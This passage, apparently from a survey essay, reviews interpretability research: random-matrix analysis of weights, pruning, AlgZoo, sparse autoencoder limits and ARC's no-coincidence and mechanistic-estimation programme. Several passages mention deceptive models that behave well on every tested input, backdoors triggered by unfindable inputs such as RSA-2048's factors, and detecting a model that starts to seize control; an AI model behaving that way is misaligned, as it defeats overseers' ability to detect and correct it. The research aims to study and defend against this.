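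Staats and colleagues found a similar pattern in Pythia by deleting a tenth of the singular values at a time. In the feed-forward layers, which process each word separately, the smallest tenth mattered more than tenths from the middle. Small singular values also became more important after fine-tuning, a second round of training on a particular task. Deleting the smallest tenth from BERT before fine-tuning hardly affected its final accuracy on yes-or-no questions, but deleting it afterwards reduced accuracy sharply.

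A network can depend on weights that training never changed, so its dependence on the bulk does not show that the bulk contains hidden learned structure. Staats and colleagues trained an image classifier whose first two layers stayed frozen at their random initial values. It reached 46 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 53.5 per cent for a fully trained network. They then deleted singular values making up 80 per cent of the total in those two layers. The fully trained network still scored 50 per cent, but the frozen one fell to chance accuracy because its later layers had adapted to the specific random weights in the first two. An explanation of such a network has to include those weights, even though they contain no pattern.

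Learned changes can also be hidden in the bulk of the spectrum. Thamm and colleagues rescaled a small classifier so that it could learn through tiny changes to its weights. It reached 50.4 per cent accuracy, against 55.2 per cent with ordinary training, although the spectrum of its second layer hardly changed. Restoring that layer's initial weights reduced accuracy to 42.3 per cent, so the change to the layer was useful. When they subtracted the initial weights, they found that the change consisted of a few strong directions and a random-looking remainder. This is the situation described earlier, in which an addition is below the detection threshold but anyone with the training record can expose it.

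A matrix can even be full of learned content and still look random. Suppose it stores a million associations, each mapping one random direction in a 4,096-dimensional space to another. If each has strength 1, a stored input produces a response of 1 along the correct output direction, and the other associations add an error of about 0.24, so a later layer can detect the response. But an association would need a strength of about 16 to stand out in the spectrum, and the matrix as a whole looks like one made of independent random numbers. Thamm and colleagues mention the case of a network trained to copy another network with random weights. It could succeed perfectly without any random-matrix test locating what it had learned.

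Memorised text might be stored in a form somewhat like a random instance, since unrelated passages have no common pattern. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) divides weight matrices into components according to how strongly the average loss depends on each. The components that matter least on average are the most likely to be used for reciting training text word for word. Finding them required recorded activations and gradients as well as the weights, so someone who can run the network has an advantage over someone who has only the weights.

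### How far networks compress

If a network performs as well without most of its weights, the values of those weights cannot have mattered much. Berlyand and colleagues pruned image classifiers by setting a chosen share of their weights to zero, with short periods of retraining. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

| Network and method | No weights removed | Half removed | 70 per cent removed |
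|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, smallest weights removed | 85.1 | 81.7 | 67.4 |
| ViT-B/16, random-looking directions removed | 85.1 | 82.6 | 71.5 |
| ViT-B/16, best method | 85.1 | 83.4 | 78.0 |
| ViT-Large/16, best method | 85.8 | 84.5 | 82.1 |
| DeiT-Tiny, best method | 72.2 | 67.7 | 52.6 |
| ResNet50, best method | 76.1 | 75.8 | 74.2 |

The best method starts by removing the smallest weights. At higher levels of pruning, it removes more than necessary and then restores the most useful ones, using the random-matrix fit to decide how much each layer can lose. It works better than removing random-looking directions directly, and Berlyand and colleagues do not regard all such directions as noise. Larger networks tend to lose less accuracy at the same level of pruning.

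Tolerance for pruning is weaker evidence of structure than it seems, because random matrices tolerate it too. Removing the smallest half of the entries in a matrix of independent Gaussian numbers reduces the sum of squares by only 7 per cent, and removing the smallest 70 per cent reduces it by 22 per cent. Tolerance for quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits, is even weaker evidence, because rounding Gaussian numbers to 16 well-chosen levels (4 bits each) causes a squared error of only about 1 per cent of the sum of squares.

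Low-rank approximation keeps only the largest singular values of a matrix and sets the rest to zero. In a square random matrix, the smaller half of the singular values account for only 11 per cent of the sum of squares, so a network that still works without them is weak evidence of structure. The evidence is stronger if the network works with only a few singular values. Nishikawa and colleagues trained a small classifier on CIFAR-10, then removed every singular value within the range expected of a random matrix from all layers. This left 51 of 250 singular values in one layer and 138 of 500 in another. The network still classified 76 per cent of images correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

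Compression of this kind shows that a shorter description of the network exists, but it doesn't make that description readable, because the weights left after pruning still need explaining. A short description can also be infeasible to find, as the list of vertices in a small planted clique appears to be. Compressibility is therefore evidence that trained weights are not random, but they could still be hard to read.

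### Small networks, explained and unexplained

Researchers have worked out in detail how some small networks compute their answers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, list work on modular arithmetic by Neel Nanda and co-authors in 2023 among the early examples. Nanda's group studied a small transformer that had learned to add numbers modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after division by 113. The network places each number at an angle around a circle, with number a at 2πka/113 for some whole number k, and combines the angles of a and b using the identity

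cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

The network then scores each candidate answer c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is 1 for the right answer. With a single k, the best wrong answer scores 0.998, so the network adds the scores for several values of k, because a wrong answer that scores high for one k scores low for another.

Success on this task shows that gradient descent can produce a clean, recognisable algorithm, at least when the task has a neat mathematical solution. It is less informative about typical networks, because researchers chose the task for its simplicity and knew the mathematics the network turned out to use.

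*AlgZoo*, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published in January 2026, is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The most thoroughly studied ones take a sequence of numbers and output the position of the second largest. ARC counts a network as explained when someone can estimate its accuracy by reasoning from its weights instead of running it on examples. It judges explanations by surprise accounting, which adds up, in bits, how surprising the facts in the explanation are and how surprising the network's accuracy still is given those facts. Understanding is complete if the total is no more than the bits of selection that training applied to the weights.

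The smallest network in ARC's case study has 10 parameters and compares two numbers. It computes a different linear function in each of several wedge-shaped regions of the input plane, and these functions determine its answer.

1. Checking the signs of the 10 weights, and whether four of them exceed 1 in size, costs 14 bits.
2. In four of the regions, checking which input has the larger coefficient is enough to show that the answer is right. This costs 4 bits.
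3. In the other two regions, the two coefficients have to be nearly equal. They agree to within about 1 part in 2,048, which costs 22 bits.

The total is 40 bits, which ARC thinks plausibly matches the amount of selection. The small mismatch in the last step implies an error rate of about one in 13,000 inputs, which is also the rate ARC measured.

The next network has 32 parameters, reads three numbers and is right 98.5 per cent of the time. ARC more or less understands it, after using approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases. The third network has 432 parameters and 16 hidden neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. Five of its neurons track the largest number seen so far, in some cases leaving out certain recent inputs. ARC used this idea to build by hand a network with 22 hidden neurons that is right 99 per cent of the time. But most of the trained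 network's other 11 neurons are densely connected and don't correspond to anything in the handmade one. The approximations used for the first five also introduce errors that grow as the analysis proceeds.

ARC therefore set a more modest goal for the 432-parameter network. It wants to estimate the network's accuracy from the weights as precisely as random testing does with the same amount of computation. This is still difficult, because testing on 10,000 inputs gives the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC said in January that reaching the goal would be a major research breakthrough.

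This failure shows that a network with few weights, all visible, is not necessarily easy to explain by ARC's standard. It is only weak evidence of computational hardness, because hardness concerns how difficulty grows with size. Also, few people had studied these networks, and the remaining neurons may contain no simple mechanism. Checking every linear region, as ARC did for the smallest network, takes exponentially more computation as depth increases, but other methods may not have this limitation.

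### Circuits with guarantees

A less ambitious goal is to find a circuit that accounts for one behaviour. Most methods test a proposed circuit on a sample of inputs while holding the rest of the network at fixed values. Hadad and colleagues instead use a verification program to prove that the circuit's output stays within a set tolerance of the full network's throughout a continuous region of inputs. They build a combined network that runs the original and the circuit on the same input, and the verifier checks whether any input in the region makes the two outputs differ by more than the tolerance. In their experiments on image classifiers, circuits found by sampling could stop matching the network after extremely small changes to the input.

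They also define what it means for a circuit to be as small as possible, and give an example in which removing one part at a time goes wrong. Let a network add six components modulo 2, where the components are

x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ ⊕ x₂, x₁ ⊕ x₂ and 0.

The total is x₂. The first component alone also gives x₂. So do the first three together, and removing any one of them makes the answer wrong, so they look like a minimal circuit unless a search removes two components at once. The second and fourth components together also give x₂, so there are two correct circuits with no components in common.

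For a network with n parts, greedy removal needs up to about n² checks to reach a circuit from which no single part can be removed, and each check may be slow. Finding a circuit that is guaranteed to be the smallest can require a search over combinations of parts. A certified circuit shows which parts are sufficient for a behaviour in the chosen region. It doesn't show how those parts compute the behaviour, and the guarantee doesn't cover inputs outside that region.

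### What sparse autoencoders leave out

The sparse autoencoder is the most widely studied method of looking for features in superposition in large language models. In this practical form of dictionary learning, a small network learns a long list of directions and is trained to reproduce each internal state of the language model as a sum of just a few of them. Researchers commonly judge a sparse autoencoder by explained variance, the share of the variation in the states that its reconstructions capture.

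Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, report an explained variance of 0.85 on real language models. Engels and Smith (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the kind of error that remains and found that a linear function of the original state predicts about half of the error vector and over 90 per cent of its length. Larger autoencoders also have high error mostly on the same pieces of text as smaller ones.

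The remainder is therefore systematic, but not necessarily meaningful. If an autoencoder ignored some directions, its error would be the part of the state along those directions, and a linear formula would predict that part perfectly even if it were noise. Repeated difficulty with the same text is better evidence that the autoencoders miss something, although it doesn't show whether a better method could find it.

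The features autoencoders do find are also hard to validate. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with randomized weights. A language model described what activated each feature, and a test measured how well the description identified the words that activated it. In many settings, particularly with larger models, features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones. When each occurrence of a word received a new random representation, scores fell to near chance.

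This happens because a random network preserves differences between words. A feature that responds only to the word "Paris" is easy to describe correctly, whether or not the network has learned anything about Paris. Heap and colleagues did find that the number of distinct words that activate a feature rises with depth in trained networks, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract ideas, but not in random ones. So although the score fails to detect learning, their results do not show that trained networks resemble random ones. They also cite earlier work in which similar scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers, and they found a clearer gap in their own smallest models.

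Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. They froze its directions or its activation patterns at random values, or let the directions move only slightly from random starting points.

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts with few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
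| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In the version with limited movement, each direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point, so it could turn by at most 37 degrees. One of the models has states with 2,304 dimensions, and its autoencoder has 73,728 directions. If a feature's direction and the starting points are all random, the nearest starting point is typically about 84 degrees from the feature. Turning it 37 degrees toward the feature still leaves it 47 degrees away, a cosine of only 0.68. The limited version could therefore score nearly as well as a fully trained autoencoder without closely matching most features.

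Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders with 131,000 features each on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. Only 30 per cent of the features appeared in both. The network may have no unique list of features, or it may have one that this method usually fails to find.

### Separating bad tools from missing or unreachable structure

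When a method fails to explain part of a network, the method may be poor, the part may have no structure, or the structure may be infeasible to find. Researchers could distinguish these cases by experimenting with planted structure.

1. Take many copies of a realistic set of weights and add a known mechanism to most of them, at a range of strengths. Leave the others unchanged.
2. Let someone who knows the mechanism test for it, to confirm that it has a measurable effect at each strength.
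3. Give the copies to researchers who don't know the mechanism, and record the weakest version that each method can find.
4. Repeat this with larger networks, and see how the limits and the running times change.

Suppose a network contains a 10,000 × 10,000 random matrix with a sparse addition of the kind described earlier, with strength 0.5, and the researchers see only the final matrix. Ignoring constants, known algorithms should find the addition easily if it involves 1 or 3 per cent of the coordinates, so failure there would mean the tools are poor. At 8 per cent, exhaustive search would succeed, but known algorithms would need about 10²⁷ steps. If every method failed at 8 per cent, however much effort went into it, and the computation required rose with size as predicted, that would be evidence of infeasible structure. At 20 per cent, the matrix doesn't contain enough information for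 any method to find the addition.

The closest experiment to this is by Korznikov and colleagues, who used artificial states. They placed 3,200 known features at random in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four kinds of autoencoder to find them. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. BatchTopK recovered only 3, although it still explained about 67 per cent of the variance. TopK's success shows that finding the features was feasible, so BatchTopK's failure was due to the autoencoder itself.

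In a more realistic version, some features were active 20,000 times as often as others. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the other three kinds recovered 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them among the most common. Yet all four explained about 71 per cent of the variance. The most common 8 per cent of features account for about 55 per cent of all activity, and the most common 43 per cent for nearly 99 per cent, so rare features hardly affect the variance explained. A rare feature could still matter a great deal for safety, for instance if it triggers a harmful behaviour.

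This grades features by how common they are rather than by strength, and it uses a single size, so it cannot locate a computational barrier. The failure on rare features could come from too few examples, the training objective or real difficulty. Nishikawa and colleagues varied strength by planting two directions, of strengths 3 and 2, in random matrices with twice as many columns as rows. The squared correlations between the recovered and planted directions were 0.94 and 0.86, as theory predicts. But both strengths are well above about 0.84, where directions in matrices of that shape become detectable, so the test did not cover the range where methods should fail.

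Adding a mechanism by hand also leaves out the effect of training, which might strengthen the mechanism or spread it across more weights. A better test would have the network learn the mechanism from data the researchers designed. The parity experiments described earlier did this, but only with secrets small enough for gradient descent to find easily.

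## Whether an explanation can be found alongside training

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) holds that every trained network has an explanation. It also hopes that a program could build this explanation during training, using about as much computation as the training does. These are separate claims, because an explanation can be short and still infeasible to find, as a small planted clique appears to be.

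### From a principle to a conjecture

According to Gowers, mathematicians believe some statements they cannot prove because the alternative would be an outrageous coincidence with no reason behind it. His principle that such coincidences always have a reason also holds for a difficult case that the Alignment Research Center mentions, in which primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 tend to outnumber those that leave 1. This happens because the two remainders balance only in a count that includes squares of primes, and the square of every odd prime leaves a remainder of 1, so among the primes alone a remainder of 3 tends to be more common.

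ARC turned the principle into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits. These consist of logic gates that never map two different inputs to the same output. Let C be a reversible circuit that takes 3n bits to 3n bits, and let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. The computational no-coincidence conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time verifier V, which receives C and an advice string π, such that:

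- for every C with property P, some π of length polynomial in the size of C makes V accept;
- for 99 per cent of random reversible circuits C, no such π exists.

ARC suggests generating a random circuit with n² layers of n gates. Each gate acts on three randomly assigned bits and is chosen at random from the 40,320 reversible three-bit gates.

Property P stands for the outrageous coincidence. Its probability is estimated by treating a random circuit as a random permutation of all 3n-bit strings.

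1. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, because the other 2n bits are free.
2. Each of them gives an output ending in n zeros with probability 2⁻ⁿ.
3. If these events are roughly independent, the probability that none of them happens is (1 − 2⁻ⁿ) raised to the power 2²ⁿ, which is about e^(−2ⁿ).

For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and about 1,000 of their outputs should also end in ten zeros. The probability that none do is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. For n = 20, the corresponding probability is about 2^(−1,500,000). There are fewer than 2^240,000 circuits of the suggested kind, so none of them should have the property by chance.

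Some circuits have property P anyway. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has it because n final zeros become n final ones, which is obvious from the circuit's structure. The conjecture is that every circuit with property P has some structure that explains why, and that a string of reasonable length can describe this structure to the verifier.

Such a description can fall short of a proof, because an explanation in ARC's sense makes a property unsurprising without guaranteeing it. Some circuits leave the first n bits alone and scramble the other 2n. For these circuits, only 2ⁿ different cases matter, each with a 2⁻ⁿ probability of violating property P, so about 37 per cent of the circuits have P. The verifier must accept all of those. If the untouched bits are the only structure to describe, it will also accept the other 63 per cent.

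If the 99 per cent were raised to 100, the verifier would never accept a circuit without property P, and the advice string would be a proof of P. Any circuit D with n input bits can be turned into a reversible circuit on three n-bit blocks x, y and z, which leaves z alone if D(x) = 1 and flips every bit of z if D(x) = 0. An input with z all zeros then gives an output with z all zeros exactly when D(x) = 1, so the new circuit has property P exactly when no input satisfies D. Short proofs of P would therefore give short proofs that a circuit or formula is unsatisfiable. This would mean that NP = coNP, which few theorists believe. The conjecture avoids this consequence because it allows the verifier to be wrong about one random circuit in a hundred.

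ARC's first attempt used circuits with one output bit and the property that this bit is always 1. A verifier can check this property well enough by running the circuit on a few random inputs, so the statement would have been true even without any explanations.

### What could settle it

Refuting the conjecture would be at least as hard as proving P ≠ NP. If NP equalled coNP, a verifier could check proofs that a circuit has property P, and the conjecture would hold as long as the property is as rare as it seems. A refutation would therefore show that NP ≠ coNP, from which P ≠ NP follows. The conjecture may also be impossible to prove. The Alignment Research Center expects that the usual axioms of mathematics cannot rule out a circuit that has property P by chance, however implausible that is. It thinks someone could still find a particular verifier that works.

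ARC settled an earlier version, about counting triangles in random graphs. It was true, but only because such graphs have too little room for structure, which made the result uninteresting. An argument from outside ARC strengthens the version about circuits. Under an extra assumption, a verifier that errs on 1 per cent of the circuits lacking property P can be turned into one that errs on an arbitrarily small share of them, though it may run much more slowly. This moves the conjecture closer to NP = coNP and so makes it somewhat harder to believe. Hilton, ARC's vice-president of research, replied that it makes no difference whether the 99 per cent refers to all random circuits or only to those lacking P, provided P is rare. If P were common, ARC would have to abandon the conjecture.

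A version about neural networks would be closer to ARC's real interest. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, looked for random networks whose outputs on different inputs are nearly independent. They showed that very wide networks with suitably scaled random weights have this property exactly when each neuron's function is nonlinear and averages zero on Gaussian inputs. ReLU does not qualify, since its output is never negative. Two inputs with a correlation of 0.5 reach correlations of 0.61, 0.68 and 0.74 after one, two and three layers of ReLU, and in a very deep network the correlation between any two inputs approaches 1. If each neuron subtracts its average output of about 0.4, the correlations become 0.43, 0.36 and 0.29, and they continue towards zero. The tanh function also works, since it is symmetric around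 zero.

For tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs, Dunbar and Aaronson propose the property that no input made up of +1s and −1s makes every output negative. As worded, this property would hold for about 37 per cent of random networks even if the outputs were fully independent, because there are 2ⁿ such inputs and each makes all n outputs negative with probability 2⁻ⁿ. No verifier could therefore accept every network with the property and reject 99 per cent of random ones. Considering only half of the outputs would fix this, because the probability would fall to about e^(−2^(n/2)). The proof also has a gap, because the outputs may be close enough to independent only if the width grows exponentially. Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their conjecture is true, but they argue that if it were false, inscrutable circuits could be common, and one should expect to find some inside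 AI models.

### Explaining structure and computing the rest

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since moved to a goal it can test, which its paper *Competing with sampling* (2025) calls the matching sampling principle. Suppose someone wants to know a network's average output on random inputs. The usual method is to run 1/ε² random inputs through the network and average the results, which gives a squared error of about ε² times the variance of the output. According to the principle, every network has an explanation about as long as its list of weights, and an estimator given that explanation can match sampling's accuracy in about the same time.

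The estimator must be mechanistic, a term ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, it may run the network on some inputs but may not assume that the network behaves similarly on the rest. Suppose its starting estimate for the average output is 0, and it then runs the network on 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would put the average near 1. A mechanistic estimator raises its estimate only to 100/2ⁿ, unless an explanation gives a reason to expect 1 on the other inputs too. The restriction matters for safety because a deceptive model could behave well on every input that anyone tries.

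The same post uses a circuit with 100 input bits to show which facts need an explanation. The circuit outputs 1 on 49 per cent of its inputs. If the outputs were independent coin tosses, the share would differ from one half by less than one part in a trillion, so something must account for the gap. Gates may share inputs, for example. In (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃), multiplying probabilities gives 1/16, but the right answer is 1/8 because x₂ appears twice, and an explanation would include this fact. Or the output may depend only on the first ten bits and happen to be 1 for 502 of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation is then that the other 90 bits do not matter. Nothing explains the number 502, and the estimator finds it by trying all the combinations.

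An explanation could record the network's average output without showing why the network produces it. To prevent this, the principle requires accurate estimates for randomly chosen questions about the network, because a short explanation can't store the answers to all possible questions.

The version that matters in practice, called "train and explain", also requires a way to find the explanation. For any training procedure that turns a random seed into weights, there should be an explaining procedure that turns the same seed into an explanation in about the same time. If the two took equally long, training and explaining a network would take twice as much computation as training it alone.

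### Beating sampling on random networks

If only structure needs explaining, an estimator should be able to work on a network with random weights without an explanation. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) showed that this is possible when the network is wide and not too deep.

Their method passes a description of all possible inputs through the network at once. Suppose a ReLU neuron in the first layer has weights 3 and 4, and its two inputs are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The weighted sum of its inputs is then Gaussian with a standard deviation of 5, so its average output is 5/√(2π), or about 2, which a program can compute without trying any inputs. Later layers are harder because their inputs are correlated and no longer Gaussian. The method therefore tracks statistics called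 cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, and higher-order cumulants measure departures from a Gaussian distribution. The program approximates each layer's cumulants from those of the previous layer.

For networks of fixed depth and width n, the method needs about n/ε² steps to reach a sufficiently small error ε, while sampling needs n²/ε². The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU. At width 256 and with the same number of arithmetic operations, the best versions of the method had a squared error about 1,000 times lower than sampling's in networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times lower in networks with four. With eight layers, the version that used the highest-order cumulants did worse than sampling.

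The advantage is greatest for rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated how often one output of a four-layer network exceeds a threshold, using about as much computation as running the network on 5,695 inputs. If the event occurs once in 570,000 inputs, a random sample of that size would contain no examples of it 99 times out of 100. Their method's typical error was below 30 per cent.

Depth remains an obstacle even in untrained networks. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes a public contest that ARC opened to improve on these algorithms, with at least $100,000 in prizes. A post by jamesrahenry reports that analytic formulas lost in the first phase, which used networks with 32 layers. So the claim that random networks need no explanation is well supported only for wide, shallow ones.

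The method also has no guarantee for trained networks. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the task to a proof by induction, in which random networks are the base case and each training step is an inductive step. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, for example if a later neuron comes to depend on the product of 20 activations. A layer of 256 neurons has about 10³⁰ groups of 20, too many to track. An explanation needs to include only the group that matters, but finding that group is a search problem with a planted answer.

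### Short explanations that nobody can find

The no-coincidence conjecture concerns only whether an advice string exists. *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) separates the two bets ARC is making. Christiano thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations. He gives less than 50-50 odds to the other bet, that finding the explanation of a network's behaviour is not much harder than finding the network.

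In 2022, the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* called finding explanations the natural candidate for the main technical risk in ARC's plan, but also gave an argument for optimism. If an explanation has no more parameters than the network, a random search for the explanation takes no longer than a random search for the network. The same holds for a search by small steps if every small change to the network requires an equally small change to the explanation.

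The post concedes that explanations are not always smaller than what they explain. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that evolves under rules that fit in about 200 bits, yet some of its regularities depend on moving patterns that take many more bits to describe. But these patterns matter only because they often arise by chance, so a search that uses as much computation as the simulation would also find them.

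ARC's argument can fail for planted clique. Naming a clique of 100 vertices among a million takes about 1,470 bits, far fewer than the 500 billion needed to describe the graph. But a sampler generates the graph in one pass, without searching, so the time this takes puts no useful bound on the time needed to search 2^1,470 candidate cliques. Training a network is an intermediate case, because gradient descent does search, but far more efficiently than trial and error. ARC's argument therefore needs an equally efficient search for explanations, and the small size of an explanation does not guarantee that such a search exists.

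The same difficulty can arise in ARC's setting of reversible circuits. Canetti, Chamon and colleagues explore a way to hide how a circuit works by making many small random changes that preserve its function. They show how to build general-purpose obfuscation from a method that can hide random circuits of limited length, under a new assumption about long random reversible circuits. Suppose someone starts with the circuit that flips every bit and applies such changes. The resulting circuit still has property P, and the list of changes is a fairly short explanation of why, since a verifier can undo them one at a time. Someone who sees only the final circuit may have no efficient way to recover the list.

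The hiding in this example comes only from many random steps, so it resembles training more closely than a hand-designed backdoor does. But training steps lower the loss on average, and nothing makes them preserve the network's function while scrambling its form.

### What the training record adds

Anyone who has the sampler's random choices knows the planted clique, because those choices include its vertices. Similarly, anyone who has the list of random changes can undo the circuit obfuscation. So neither example contradicts the "train and explain" version of ARC's principle, which gives the explaining procedure the same random seed as the training procedure.

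Cryptographers expect that obfuscation can hide everything about a program except its input-output behaviour, and a network's weights could in principle conceal an algorithm in the same way. In the worst case, analysing the finished weights would then be hopeless. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* proposes to avoid this problem by recording each new structure as it enters the weights during training.

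In the simplest case, the training record can be used to locate what changed, as Thamm and colleagues showed by subtracting a small classifier's initial weights from its trained weights. Suppose the difference is a single strong direction v that feeds into a direction u. We then know where the change is, but not which property of the input v represents or what the later layers do with u.

The random choices in a training run, unlike those of the planted clique sampler, do not include the answer. They are the initial weights and the order of the examples, and neither describes anything the network will learn. The network's mechanisms form during the training steps, which a record of the run shows only as changes to millions or billions of numbers. That record determines the explanation, if there is one, but the final weights also determine it.

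A short program and a random seed can determine all of a network's weights without explaining them. In a post, the Alignment Research Center gives the example of AlphaZero, a game-playing system trained without any human games. The program is short because it needs only the rules of some board games and a learning algorithm, but running it repeats the entire training and produces the same unexplained weights. The Center suggests that an explanation might be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before.

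The record of training helps in one situation where inspecting the weights could not. Suppose a training procedure draws many random networks and keeps the one with the highest average output. That network's average is high by luck, and no structure in the network explains it. A program that runs alongside the selection can record that the network was an extreme draw, and the estimator can correct for this. The estimator has to rely on the record without verifying it, because nothing in the weights confirms it. ARC accepts this because it wants accurate estimates rather than proofs.

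For a network with a trillion weights at two bytes each, a record of every intermediate state over a million training steps would take up two million terabytes. Storing the seed and the data instead takes much less space, but recovering the intermediate states then takes as much computation as training again. This is a reason to build the explanation during training, as ARC intends.

ARC has made partial progress on networks with a very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the weights after that layer. The output of such a network is approximately a polynomial in the inputs. The explanation can store the polynomial's coefficients, and ARC believes that a program could update them alongside gradient descent. When *Competing with sampling* appeared, the unsolved part was computing the average output from the coefficients quickly enough.

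For networks in general, the leading idea from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) is compression. The explanation would describe a more structured distribution from which the weights look like a typical random draw, so that the methods for random networks would apply again. ARC admits that this does not quite work as stated. For example, a network might first apply a one-way function to its own weights, and the structure that matters could be in the result rather than in the weights. ARC also says it is unclear whether a program could find the compressed form in the time that training takes. It writes that "we don't have a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand".

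ARC also wants to train out behaviours whose triggers nobody can find. *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. Removing such a behaviour would require estimating how the model behaves on inputs that nobody can generate.

### Facts about the world and facts about the network

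David Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher who called the no-coincidence principle dubious, left ARC because he had come to doubt its plans. Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, has since answered several of Matolcsi's objections.

Matolcsi's most worrying example against the principle is the Hadamard conjecture, that square tables of +1s and −1s with mutually perpendicular rows exist for every size divisible by four. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true, but he and his colleagues could not find even an informal reason why. ARC must therefore hold that the conjecture either is false or has a simple explanation that everyone has missed.

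Matolcsi worries more about facts that have no explanation inside the network. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because its training texts do, and they do so because of American politics. An explanation has to accept such facts as given. But then it could also accept as given that the model behaves well whenever anyone asks it to, and a deceptive model would go unnoticed. He sees no principled way to decide which facts an explanation may take as given.

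Christiano answers that only facts about the outside data may go unexplained. ARC used to imagine treating some results of computation as brute facts too, such as that a queen is worth nine pawns. It now holds that everything inside a purely computational system has an explanation. An estimator should be able to estimate how much losing the queen lowers a chess program's chance of winning, and do so more accurately than by playing games with the same amount of computation. The facts about the data that an explanation assumes should preferably be simple. It takes very few parameters to express that "Obama" follows "Barack", whereas "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model.

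This gives a clear criterion, but applying it requires a way to separate what a network has learned about the world from how it computes. Christiano agrees that this separation still needs work, and ARC has put off that work until it can explain networks in purely computational settings.

Matolcsi also asked how a search for explanations would be directed to the parts that matter. A model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting the two facts. A program looking for the best explanation could use up its time deriving a theory of gravity that the model does not contain, and never reach the parts that matter for safety. Christiano replied that the program no longer has to choose what to explain, because it builds one explanation of everything the network has learned. For a trillion-parameter network, this explanation has roughly a trillion parameters.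 It leaves out details that have no structure, which the estimator computes when it has time. A very specific question may need extra advice about as long as the question itself.

The reply removes the problem of priorities by requiring the explanation to cover all the learned structure, which is a larger task. It also leaves open how a program would find the extra advice for a specific question, which could again require a hard search.

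Matolcsi raises another risk for any plan that depends on the training record. A developer may build on a base model that it trained years earlier, when nobody was building an explanation during training. He thinks this could make the plan unworkable, and that ARC might have to ask the developer to train a new model from scratch.

No person could read an explanation of this size, but it would be useful for making estimates. In the comments on his post, Christiano gives the example of a chess program that sometimes decides not to play well. The explanation would never contain the word "trying", but the estimated chance of winning would fall in those games. Similarly, the estimated chance that an investigation would uncover something terrible should rise sharply when a model starts to seize control.

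Matolcsi thinks the full plan has about zero chance of working, and recalls that his former colleagues usually said 10 to 20 per cent. Christiano now says about 10 per cent, counting only success before broadly superhuman AI makes ARC's work obsolete. He thinks explaining the small AlgZoo networks would be a huge milestone, which ARC has not yet reached. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.
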